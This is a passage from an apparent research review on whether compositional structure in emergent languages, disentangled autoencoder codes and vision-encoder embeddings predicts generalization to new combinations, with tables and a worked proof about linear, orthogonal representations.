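A ceiling effect can't explain the result on the harder test. The small networks were far from perfect there, and their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. Late in training, regularity still did not predict which runs did well.

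A narrow range of structure scores might explain it instead. Suppose every increase of 0.1 in topsim adds 10 points of accuracy, and all other influences together produce a standard deviation of 10 points in accuracy. If topsim has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, it also produces a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation is 10 / √(10² + 10²), or 0.71. If topsim varies less across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02, it produces a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the correlation falls to 2 / √(2² + 10²), or 0.20. The effect of topsim on accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second correlation would be hard to detect with 20 runs.

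None of Conklin and Smith's languages came close to full regularity. The most regular run had an average variation of 0.43, where 0 is perfectly regular. Conklin accepts that regularity might predict accuracy again among languages that are almost fully regular.

Another possible explanation is that every receiver is a new learner early in training. Chaabouni and colleagues had already found that new receivers learn structured languages faster. Conklin considers this explanation but doubts that results for fixed languages apply here, because the sender keeps changing its language while the receiver learns. The two explanations could both be true, since the receiver may later adapt to the language's irregularities.

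Network size produced the clearest separation between structure and generalization. These are the averages at each run's best epoch on the harder test:

| Units in the hidden layer | Average variation | Posdis | Accuracy, random test (%) | Accuracy, harder test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 97.5 | 72.9 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 97.7 | 82.1 |
| 800 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 97.5 | 81.3 |

Larger networks developed more variable languages, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.69 between size and each measure of variation. Size did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the harder test. Conklin and Smith compare the link between size and variation with research on human learners, in which people with less memory are thought to make irregular input more regular.

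The result also makes structure scores hard to compare across network sizes. A posdis of 0.08 would look worryingly low in a network with 250 units but is normal in one with 800, which generalizes at least as well. A threshold set on small networks could therefore mislead researchers about large ones. Pooling the three sizes would also tend to hide any link between structure and generalization within each size.

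A low score doesn't mean that a language has no recognisable structure. Conklin and Smith examined the small network whose language had the freest word order. The language's posdis was only 0.26, but it usually encoded the verb at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of research on emergent languages, concludes from Conklin and Smith's experiment that compositional structure reliably emerges and helps generalization, and that networks and people therefore probably never differed in this respect. This conclusion is too strong, because Conklin and Smith treated successful generalization as the sign that a language was compositional. Their independent evidence is about regularity, and it supports a link only early in training.

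### Choosing the structure in advance

When networks invent their own languages, a third factor can always produce the correlation. For example, a lucky starting point might lead a pair of networks both to a more compositional code and to better generalization. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) ruled this out by choosing the languages themselves. Their paper, *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, is the published version of their experiment in which networks learned ten languages developed by groups of people. The languages' topsim scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.85, a much wider range than in the experiments with invented codes. Each language had labels for only 23 scenes.

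The networks eventually learned all ten languages fairly well, and the advantage of structured languages on familiar scenes shrank with training. On new scenes the advantage grew, which is the opposite of what Conklin and Smith found late in training. The difference may be due to the wider range of scores, to the languages staying fixed while the networks learned them, or both.

A network's score on new scenes in this experiment depends partly on how well it imitates the structure of its language. Galke and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem: how similar the labels were that different networks gave to the same new scene. The labels were more similar when the networks had learned a more structured language. This suggests that more structured languages make it clearer how to label new scenes, though agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct.

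The design supports a causal claim about the languages, because the networks differed only in which language they learned and in their random starting points. It is weaker evidence about compositionality itself, because the 1,000 networks learned only ten languages, which also differed in other ways. For example, one language of middling structure marked diagonal movement without giving its direction, which made it easier to learn but less informative. Galke and colleagues also describe their test as in-domain and call in-domain generalization a prerequisite for out-of-domain generalization.

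The experiment also varied the structure of the training data, not the structure of the networks' internal codes. It therefore doesn't show that someone could examine the internal codes of two networks trained on the same data and tell which will generalize better.

*CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) came closer to intervening on the code. Its sender has a codebook, a list of learnable vectors that serve as its words. In the first stage of training, the sender sees groups of objects that share one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learns a word for each concept. In the second stage, it combines these words to describe images. *CTD* tested the sender on phrases that had not appeared in the second stage.

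The method achieved perfect accuracy and perfect compositionality scores on several datasets, sometimes without any training in the second stage. Two other ways of producing discrete messages did much worse and gained nothing from the first stage, so its additional data alone can't explain the improvement. But the codebook and the two-stage training work together. The experiment shows that the combination produces both structure and generalization, but not how much the structure contributes to generalization. Carmeli and colleagues also report that the part of training that rewards accuracy often competes with the part that keeps the sender's vectors close to the codebook's words, which usually raises some of the compositionality scores.

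*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers one theory of why structured languages and easy generalization might develop together. It analyses simplified networks in which each generation learns briefly from the outputs of the one before. A network with a single layer learns all the patterns in a language at once, so every generation loses some of each pattern and the language eventually disappears. With more layers, easier patterns survive while harder ones drop out, and the language becomes more compositional. Later learners can then use its regularity to handle new meanings. This fits the finding that new receivers benefit from structure, but it explains less about pairs that train together from the start and never pass their language on.

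### The results side by side

The studies used different metrics, so the ranges of scores are not directly comparable:

| Study | Networks compared | Test | Structure scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auersperger and Pecina | 20 pairs of each of two designs | Objects with a value from only three training pairs | Average posdis 0.32 and 0.71; average topsim 0.53 and 0.83 | No success with low scores, but many failures with high ones |
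| Denamganaï and Walker | 60 pairs across six tests | New combinations, scattered or clustered | Topsim, shown only in plots | Correlation of 0.14 overall; −0.50 to 0.81 in single tests |
| Cheng and colleagues | 30 pairs on one game | New combinations; unseen values | Topsim 0.26 to 0.43 | Correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Conklin and Smith | 20 pairs of each of three sizes | Random split; maximum compound divergence | Average posdis 0.08 to 0.24 | Regularity predicts accuracy early in training but not late (small networks) |
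| Galke and colleagues | 1,000 networks, ten languages | New scenes from the same domain | Topsim 0.09 to 0.85 | More systematic labels after learning structured languages |
| *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* | 80 runs of one game | New combinations of two properties | Posdis mostly below 0.3 or above 0.4 | Correlation of 0.43 with topsim |

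## Does disentanglement in image models predict success on new combinations?

Like the emergent-language studies, studies of image models test whether compositional structure predicts generalization, but they measure that structure in vectors instead of messages. The structure they look for is disentanglement, ideally with one number in the vector for shape, another for size and another for position. High disentanglement on familiar images does not reliably predict success on new combinations. A model can separate shape from position in every training image and still misread or misdraw a square in a place where it has never seen one. Some studies report positive correlations, but mostly across models that also differ in other ways. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still calls the relationship an open topic of debate.

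### How an autoencoder learns separate coordinates

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, often ten, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Most studies use artificial images whose factors the researchers control. The dataset dSprites, for example, has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In an ideal code, each factor has its own number, or coordinate, so moving the shape to the right changes only one coordinate.

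Rebuilding images does not by itself favour such a code. Most methods therefore start from a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The decoder receives a random value drawn from that distribution. A popular version is β-VAE, one of the methods that Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. Its training minimises:

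reconstruction error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The sum measures how far each coordinate departs from a standard normal distribution. A coordinate that does not depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and adds nothing to the penalty. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 adds about 2.3, or 18.5 if β is 8, so it lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that. The penalty also favours coordinates that vary independently of one another, as the factors in these datasets do. Two related methods, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, penalise dependence between coordinates more directly.

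Independence doesn't guarantee one coordinate per factor. If horizontal and vertical position were normally distributed with equal spread, rotating both axes by 45 degrees would give coordinates that were just as independent. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards how well a code separates the factors.

### How to score disentanglement

A standard score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it compares the coordinate that carries the most information about the factor with the runner-up:

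MIG = average over factors of [I(factor; best coordinate) − I(factor; second-best coordinate)] / H(factor)

This closely resembles posdis, except that posdis starts from a message position and compares attributes, while MIG starts from a factor and compares coordinates.

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) shows that MIG and similar scores can rank a worse code above a better one. Suppose images show blue or yellow squares and circles. The first coordinate is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for blue circles and yellow squares. It identifies either colour or shape correctly 75% of the time, which is 0.19 bits about each. If the second coordinate is pure noise, MIG is 0.19. If the second coordinate instead identifies shape 70% of the time (0.12 bits) and reveals nothing about colour, the code is closer to the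 ideal, because the first coordinate only has to stop encoding shape. But the gap between the two coordinates' information about shape shrinks to 0.07, and MIG, which averages the gaps for colour and shape, falls to 0.13.

Like posdis, MIG misses information that is spread over several coordinates. If the XOR of two coordinates gives the shape, a third coordinate that also encodes shape will get full credit, as if it were the only source of that information.

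Mahon and colleagues propose two replacements that each match every factor with a different coordinate. Single-neuron classification measures how accurately the matched coordinate alone identifies the factor. Neuron knockout measures how much accuracy a classifier loses without that coordinate. Many other studies use DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which trains a model to predict the factors from the code and checks whether each coordinate matters for only one factor.

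### Drawing new combinations

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths and left out different amounts of data. For an easy test on dSprites, they divided each factor into three ranges and left out only small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner, one of the 243 resulting combinations. For a harder test, they left out every square in the right half of the image, which removed a sixth of the dataset. The models still saw squares on the left, and ellipses and hearts on the right.

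Every model passed the easy test and failed the harder one, whatever its DCI score, but they failed in different ways. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew a clean but wrong shape there, usually the most similar one they had seen in that place. The results were much the same on 3D Shapes, a dataset of colour images that show one object in a room.

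Every model passed and failed the same tests, so a structure score could only predict differences in reconstruction error. Montero and colleagues found no benefit from disentanglement there either. But a blob that covers the right pixels can score well on this measure, so it could hide an advantage. The study is better evidence that disentanglement is insufficient for generalization than that the two are uncorrelated.

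The clearest evidence that disentanglement isn't sufficient for success on new combinations comes from a decoder trained without an encoder. The decoder received the true value of every factor, so its input was perfectly disentangled, but it still couldn't draw squares on the right.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* examines how this can happen. Its network receives a horizontal and a vertical position as separate inputs and has to draw a blurred dot there. No training image has a dot in a central square, but every horizontal and every vertical position occurs in some training image. When the inputs specify a position inside the square, the network draws several dots. Its output is close to a blend of training images that match the horizontal position and training images that match the vertical one.

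The researchers also measured how well each layer of the network separates the dot's horizontal and vertical positions. They calculated how the layer's activations change when the dot moves slightly sideways and when it moves slightly upwards. These two changes are perpendicular if the layer keeps the positions separate. The separation gradually declined from layer to layer.

Two remedies worked. One gave each position its own image-sized pattern inside the network and penalised complexity, which pushed the patterns towards simple stripes. The other added training images of single stripes, a vertical one for each horizontal position and a horizontal one for each vertical position. A blurred dot is the product of two such stripes, bright only where they cross. After training on stripes alone, the network drew a cross at the right place in the gap, and a few ordinary dots taught it to keep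 only the centre. With dots alone, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the image's width, so doubling the width required eight times as many images, compared with twice as many when stripes were added.

The stripes work because they show each factor in isolation. This is easy for a position on one axis, but a shape can't be drawn without also giving it a position. The researchers describe the task as a toy and don't claim that the remedies apply everywhere.

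### Encoding new combinations

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether the decoder is the only problem, in which case the encoder's code could still be right for images that the decoder draws wrongly. To get highly disentangled codes, they first trained models on a harder task. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. The models they examined most closely typically had alignment scores above 0.95.

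Although these models were highly disentangled on familiar images, their encoders gave the wrong codes to left-out combinations, such as a square on the right. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes for new combinations shifted and overlapped with those for familiar ones. The same thing happened when Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values. It also happened when they trained a decoder on the complete dataset, froze it, and retrained only the encoder on data without the left-out combinations.

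Montero and colleagues also found that models correctly handled new pairings of floor colour and wall colour, and of object shape and background colour. In these cases, each factor controls its own part of the image. They call factors interactive when the factors jointly control the same pixels, as shape and horizontal position do.

Adding and subtracting images, which worked for linearly factorized vectors, shows the difference. A pink floor with a white wall, plus a red floor with a blue wall, minus a red floor with a white wall, gives a pink floor with a blue wall. But a square on the left, plus an ellipse on the right, minus an ellipse on the left, gives an ellipse on the right and some fragments of the square on the left, instead of a square on the right. Neural networks can do more than add, but their typical error on dSprites was also to produce an ellipse in place of the square.

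A disentanglement score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A model can separate two pairs of factors equally well on familiar images but generalize to new combinations of only one pair. Two models with more specialised designs, CascadeVAE and Commutative LieGroupVAE, also failed when the factors interacted.

A 2026 reply, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, changes how the network combines factors instead of how it separates them. It represents an object as a sum of pairs, each binding a slot, such as colour, to a value, such as red. The network can then look up or replace the value in one slot without affecting the others. On a version of the image-editing task, a single such layer had a lower error than ordinary attention or a residual network on left-out combinations such as red squares.

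However, the network received the true factors as input, so it skipped the hardest part, which is encoding an image. Its "interacting" factors are also simpler than shape and position in a picture. In one condition, the input included an extra number equal to the sum of scale and position, and in the other, it included a linear mixture of shape and colour. The results show that an explicit slot structure can help once a good code exists, but not that it fixes the encoding errors.

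### Reading codes with a simple classifier

Xu and colleagues judged codes by how easily a simple classifier could learn from them. They trained autoencoders on a random 10% of the possible combinations, froze the autoencoders, and used 500 labelled images to train linear readouts that predicted each factor. They then tested the readouts on new combinations.

Increasing β raised the disentanglement scores but made the readouts less accurate on new combinations. In most cases the best value of β was 0, which removes the penalty. On dSprites, four disentanglement scores, including MIG and DCI, were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with generalization. Readouts from layers before or after the disentangled code were often better than readouts from the code itself. Autoencoders that passed the image through an emergent language generalized better still, although topsim did not strongly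 predict which of them did best.

The negative correlation may have a simpler cause than disentanglement. A larger β penalizes information in the code more heavily, so the code may lose details that any readout would need, even for familiar images. Pooling results from models with different values of β could then produce a negative correlation, as pooling different channels did in the emergent-language studies.

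An experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, supports this explanation. They gave each factor a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for information. They used the same 10% split and 500 labels as Xu and colleagues, with 15 runs per method. The results on 3D Shapes were:

| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy on new combinations, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
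|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that vectors make both good disentanglement and strong generalization possible. But accuracy rose for all four methods, while DCI clearly fell for two of them and barely changed for a third. An ordinary autoencoder with no pressure towards disentanglement also generalized better when its code was larger. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the larger code.

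Among runs of a single vector-based method that differed only in their random starting points, higher disentanglement correlated with more accurate classification of new combinations. But when the readout estimated the factors as numbers, the correlation was zero or slightly negative.

Yang and colleagues also made artificial codes from the true factor values, which separates disentanglement from generalization more cleanly than trained networks can:

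| Code | DCI | Accuracy on new combinations | R² on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True values, mixed by a random reversible matrix | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True values, shifted and rescaled differently for training and test images | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Here R² measures how well the readout estimates the numbers, where 1 is perfect. As with the rotated coordinates, a linear readout can undo the mixing. The shifted code still has one coordinate per factor among the new images, so its DCI is nearly perfect. But the readout fails because a value that meant "small" in training now means something else. This resembles the encoding error that Montero and colleagues found. Even a score computed on new images can miss this problem, because it doesn't check whether the code uses the same values for familiar and unfamiliar images, as the readout requires.

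### A positive correlation with corrected scores

Mahon and colleagues did find that disentanglement goes with better generalization. They chose a shape and a size, left out every image that combined the two, and trained autoencoders on the rest. They then trained a classifier to read the factors from the code. For β-VAE, the accuracies below are adjusted so that 0 means no better than guessing:

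| Dataset | Factor | Random test images (%) | Left-out combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape | 82 | 0 |
| dSprites | Size | 66 | 62 |
| 3D Shapes | Shape | 96 | 33 |
| 3D Shapes | Size | 97 | 68 |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | Shape | 91 | 89 |
| MPI3D | Size | 77 | 4 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, performance on unseen combinations drops sharply for one factor but hardly at all for the other. This would occur if the encoder represented an unseen combination as a familiar one, such as a small square as a small ellipse.

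The classifier may be partly responsible for the failures. If its training data contain no small squares, it can learn that small objects are never squares, and then fail even with a perfect code. Mahon and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much, because a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule, mostly did even worse. But a linear classifier can learn to lower the score for "square" whenever an object is small. The linear classifier was also weak in ordinary tests, where it identified the factors of β-VAE's dSprites images only 46% of the time on average.

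Across six kinds of model and three datasets, accuracy on left-out combinations correlated at 0.85 with single-neuron classification, 0.57 with MIG and 0.49 with DCI. These figures combine datasets of very different difficulty. On 3D Shapes alone, the correlations were 0.85, 0.80 and 0.72, so differences between datasets can't fully explain the correlations.

Differences in disentanglement between models might predict success on new combinations. A version of PartedVAE that had learned from some labelled images had the highest single-neuron classification score on 3D Shapes and was also the best at identifying both factors of a left-out combination. Across the published averages for the six models, this score correlates at about 0.90 with success on both factors. Without that model, the correlation is 0.67, and five models are too few to tell whether a correlation of that size is real.

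Mahon and colleagues argue that the 2021 study by Montero and colleagues missed the link between disentanglement and success on new combinations because it tested fewer models and judged them by the decoder's pixel error. The criticism has some merit for that study, but in the 2022 experiments, which examined encoders directly, highly disentangled encoders still failed.

### Vision transformers

The most favourable evidence comes from larger networks. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. The task was to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, but in the generalization experiment each shape appeared in only two colours during training.

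They measured disentanglement by intervening on the network. They searched its activations for one set of directions that encodes colour and another that encodes shape, then copied the contents of the colour directions from one image into another. If colour and shape are disentangled, the network's answer should change as if the object had been repainted and kept its shape. The score is the share of these interventions that have the predicted effect.

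Across networks with five kinds of pretraining and one with none, those with higher scores were more accurate on new shape-colour pairs and on entirely new shapes and colours. They were also more accurate on familiar pairs, so the score may partly reflect how well each network had learned the task. A network that answers at random can't score well, because swaps would not change its answers in the predicted way. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data could explain why some networks developed the cleanest separation, and more data could also improve generalization in other ways. Some of the images used to find the directions contained pairs that the network had not seen in training, so the score did not predict generalization from familiar data alone.

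An experiment with untrained networks gets closer to cause and effect. Lepori and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the network for keeping shape and colour in separate directions. In other runs they added a term that rewarded a fixed order of processing, in which attention first stays within each object and then compares the two:

| Added term | Accuracy, familiar pairs (%) | Accuracy, new pairs (%) | Gap (points) |
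|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 0.5 |
| Disentanglement | 94.6 | 86.1 | 8.5 |
| Order of processing | 93.9 | 92.3 | 1.6 |

Disentanglement raised accuracy on new pairs by ten points, which is good evidence that it helped. It raised accuracy on familiar pairs by even more, so the gap between the two grew. Comparing gaps is a little unfair, because a network that has barely learned the task has little accuracy to lose on new pairs. The term for processing order is a fairer benchmark. It produced nearly the same accuracy as disentanglement on familiar pairs and six points more on new ones, so how the network used its code mattered at least as much as whether training directly rewarded separate factors.

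On a harder task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Neither term alone raised accuracy on new combinations above 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. With both terms, the network reached 94% on familiar combinations and 77% on new ones.

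## Must a model that generalizes to new combinations have compositional representations?

Under one demanding definition of generalization, a model must have compositional representations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh study fixed encoders with linear readouts. They prove that the representations must be linearly factorized if new readouts, trained on different subsets of the combinations, all recognise every combination and agree with one another. If the readouts don't have to agree, a model can recognise every combination without this structure. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear decoders, so it is compatible with earlier experiments in which entangled representations generalized.

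### What the model must be able to do

The theorem concerns embeddings, the vectors that a fixed encoder produces for its inputs. Each input has k concepts, such as colour and shape, and each concept has two values. For each concept, a linear readout computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and predicts one value if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Many vision models work this way. For example, CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions, classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", so each phrase acts as a linear readout.

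Uselis and colleagues require three things:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some region of the embedding space that the readouts would label with that combination. If no point counts as both blue and a circle, no encoder can put a blue circle in the right place.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted training set classify every combination correctly, including those outside the training set.
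- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give each input the same probabilities. If one colour readout gives a picture a 90% chance of being blue, they all must.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but the weaker condition is useful for working out how many dimensions an embedding needs.

The theorem covers two rules about which training sets are permitted. The first permits any set of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them. The second permits sets made up of one anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts there are 1,024 combinations, so a training set has 513 of them under the first rule and 11 under the second. The requirements apply to every permitted set, so one successful training run isn't enough to meet them.

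If a system meets all three requirements, and gradient descent trains its readouts with the usual cross-entropy loss, then the embedding z of any combination c is a sum of one vector per concept:

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

In addition, the difference between one concept's two vectors is perpendicular to the difference between any other concept's two vectors:

[uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0)] · [uⱼ(1) − uⱼ(0)] = 0 for i ≠ j

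### Why four embeddings must form a rectangle

With two concepts, both rules permit the same training sets, which are any three of the four objects. Suppose an encoder places a red triangle at (0, 0), a blue triangle at (6, 0) and a red circle at (0, 4). According to the theorem, the blue circle must be at (6, 4), which is blue triangle plus red circle minus red triangle. The four embeddings are the corners of a rectangle, and any three determine the fourth.

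To see what goes wrong elsewhere, move the blue circle to (7, 4). When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides. It crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint, at a right angle. The colour boundary then depends on which object is missing from training:

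| Object left out of training | Colour boundary, blue circle at (6, 4) | Colour boundary, blue circle at (7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | x = 3 | x = 3 |
| Red circle | x = 3 | x = 3 |
| Blue triangle | x = 3 | x = 3.5 |
| Red triangle | x = 3 | y = 4x − 10 |

With either encoder, the colour and shape readouts classify all four objects correctly, whichever object is missing. But when the blue circle is at (7, 4), the colour readouts differ at other points in the space, which violates stability.

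The proof shows that only a rectangle avoids such disagreements. It scales each readout so that the nearest examples of the two classes score −1 and +1. For two concepts, it goes as follows:

1. If the blue circle is missing from training, the blue triangle is the only blue example. It must therefore be the nearest one to the boundary, with a colour score of exactly +1. Each of the four objects is the only one of its colour in some training set. Because of stability, the colour readout is the same every time, so every blue object scores +1 and every red object −1, whatever its shape. In the same way, every circle has a shape score of +1 and every triangle −1.
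2. The shortest line from the blue triangle to the red objects ends at some fraction λ of the way from the red triangle to the red circle. The shortest line from the red triangle to the blue objects ends at some fraction γ of the way from the blue triangle to the blue circle. Both lines cross the same gap at right angles, so they are the same step in opposite directions.
3. The first step raises the shape score by 2λ, and the second raises it by 2γ. Opposite steps must have opposite effects, so λ = −γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero, and the line from the blue triangle ends exactly at the red triangle.
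4. The same argument applies to the circles. Changing blue to red therefore adds the same vector for both shapes, which is linear factorization. That vector leaves the shape score unchanged, so it is perpendicular to the one that turns triangles into circles.

With more concepts, the argument applies to each in turn. The proof requires the scaling because gradient descent on separable classes increases the weights indefinitely, and only the boundary's position converges.

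The result therefore depends on stability. Uselis and colleagues constructed other embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly but that are far from factorized. Some of these examples in three dimensions scored between 0.32 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 means perfect factorization. They argue that such arrangements are undesirable because embeddings can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, where a small disturbance would change the answer. This is a good reason to want stability, but many useful models might have readouts that agree only roughly. The researchers call exact agreement an idealization and leave approximate agreement to future work, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum factorization score for a model that generalizes well but imperfectly.

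### The converse and the number of dimensions

The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. If the embeddings are factorized and the concepts' difference vectors are perpendicular, readouts trained on any permitted set will generalize and agree. If two embeddings differ in colour, any other difference between them is perpendicular to the colour difference, so by Pythagoras's theorem it can only increase the distance between them. The shortest line between the two colours therefore joins objects that differ only in colour. Any training set that has more than half of all combinations, or is built around an anchor, contains such a pair for every concept. The maximum-margin boundary for each concept is therefore the same for every permitted set.

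If the embeddings are factorized but not perpendicular, readouts that handle every combination can still exist, but ordinary training may not find them. A linear readout that works on familiar combinations may also still fail on new ones. *Beyond Decodability* reports that networks trained from scratch often had features that a linear readout could decode, but lacked the linear structure needed for new combinations.

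Uselis and colleagues also prove that k concepts require at least k dimensions. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of values per concept, because all the values of a concept such as size can lie along one line. When the researchers optimized embeddings directly, cross-entropy usually needed close to k dimensions, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question often needed about 2k.

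A stricter readout, which must give one score to all matches and another to all mismatches, requires 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k concepts with n values each. For six concepts with ten values each, that is 55 dimensions instead of 6. The pretrained encoders the researchers tested have 384 to 1,280 dimensions, and the test datasets have at most seven concepts, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the encoders' imperfect structure.

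### How closely trained encoders fit

Uselis and colleagues tested several families of pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from captioned images using different losses, and DINO, which learned from images alone. They tested the encoders on coloured versions of the dSprites shapes, MPI3D's images of objects on a robot arm, and PUG-Animal's computer-generated pictures of 68 animal characters against 64 backgrounds.

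To calculate the linear-factorization score, they first trained linear readouts on the frozen embeddings and discarded any part of the embeddings that the readouts couldn't use. They then rescaled the rest so that every direction had the same variance. To estimate the vector for a value such as blue, they averaged the embeddings of all blue images. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, had earlier approximated embeddings as combinations of a small set of such vectors, which they called "ideal words". With the average embedding subtracted, the score is:

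R² = 1 − Σ ‖z(c) − Σᵢ uᵢ(cᵢ)‖² / Σ ‖z(c)‖²

The outer sums run over all images. A score of 1 means that the concept vectors rebuild every embedding exactly.

The rescaling prevents one strong direction from dominating the score. In one artificial example, a two-dimensional code with no information about the second concept scored 0.99 without rescaling and 0.56 with it. Even with rescaling, a score near 0.5 could mean that every direction is about half explained, or that half the directions are fully explained and the rest not at all.

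On each dataset, every pretrained encoder scored higher than a CLIP-style network with random weights. The pretrained encoders scored about 0.4 to 0.6, and the random network scored 0.12 to 0.42. The random network's best score shows that some of this structure comes from the images and the network design rather than from training.

The part that the concept vectors leave unexplained is spread over many directions, but it could still be structured. If an encoder added a separate vector for each of the 4,352 pairs of animal and background, those vectors would also spread over many directions. So Uselis and colleagues' conclusion that the unexplained part isn't structured doesn't follow from its spread.

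The encoders came closer to the perpendicular arrangement. The directions for different values had an average absolute cosine (0 for perpendicular, 1 for parallel) of 0.09 to 0.12 across concepts, compared with 0.32 in the random network. Low values are partly expected in a large space, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The contrast with the random network is better evidence that training separates the concepts than the low values alone.

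### Does the score predict accuracy?

To measure generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders with higher factorization scores had more accurate readouts on all three datasets. The trend held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was nearly perfect. The researchers report scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the link isn't directly comparable with the correlations in studies of emergent languages.

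Accuracy here is averaged over concepts, so it overstates how often the readouts get a whole combination right. If readouts for six concepts are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, all six are right only 53% of the time.

The tested combinations were new to the readouts but not necessarily to the encoders, which were trained on huge image collections. An encoder might represent a combination well because it has seen many similar images. To reduce this problem, the researchers also used phrases as readouts on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a set of images described by an adjective and a noun, and found the same trend. Both datasets came out after the original CLIP models and contain many unnatural combinations. This is useful evidence about the older encoders but weaker evidence about SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, which came out in 2025, two years after PUG-Animal.

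The score also uses data from the held-out combinations. The researchers averaged embeddings over all combinations, then checked how well the averages reconstructed all the embeddings. If an encoder puts blue circles in the wrong place, this lowers the score and can also make the readouts misclassify blue circles. Some of the relationship may therefore come from measuring the same errors twice. Forecasting generalization would require estimating the concept vectors and the score from the training combinations alone.

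The encoders differ in size and training data as well as structure. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the same three researchers found that diverse training data encourages structured representations and helps models learn new combinations, so the data could cause both.

### Pair-specific codes and memorization

The unexplained part of an embedding matters because a readout can use it to memorize. Lippl and Stachenfeld work out the consequences for the kernel models described earlier, which learn a linear readout from a fixed representation. For inputs with two parts, they measure the share of the representation, S, that encodes each part separately. The remaining share, 1 − 2S, is specific to the pair. When S = 0.5, nothing is specific to the pair and the embeddings are exactly factorized.

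In their addition task, each part has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model must output the sum. Training includes only pairs in which at least one part comes from a small set of p values. If the average of those values is zero, the model's output for a new pair is the right answer multiplied by:

m = pS / [1 + (p − 2)S]

With S = 0.4, the model gives these answers for the new pair 3 and 4:

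| Values in the training set | p | m | Output for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| −2, 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 5.6 |
| −2, −1, 1, 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 6.2 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shrinkage a memorization leak. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, which usually spreads the answer over all the available features, including the pair-specific ones. A new pair doesn't activate the pair-specific features from training, so their share of the answer is missing. At S = 0.5, the pair-specific features hold none of the answer, so m is 1.

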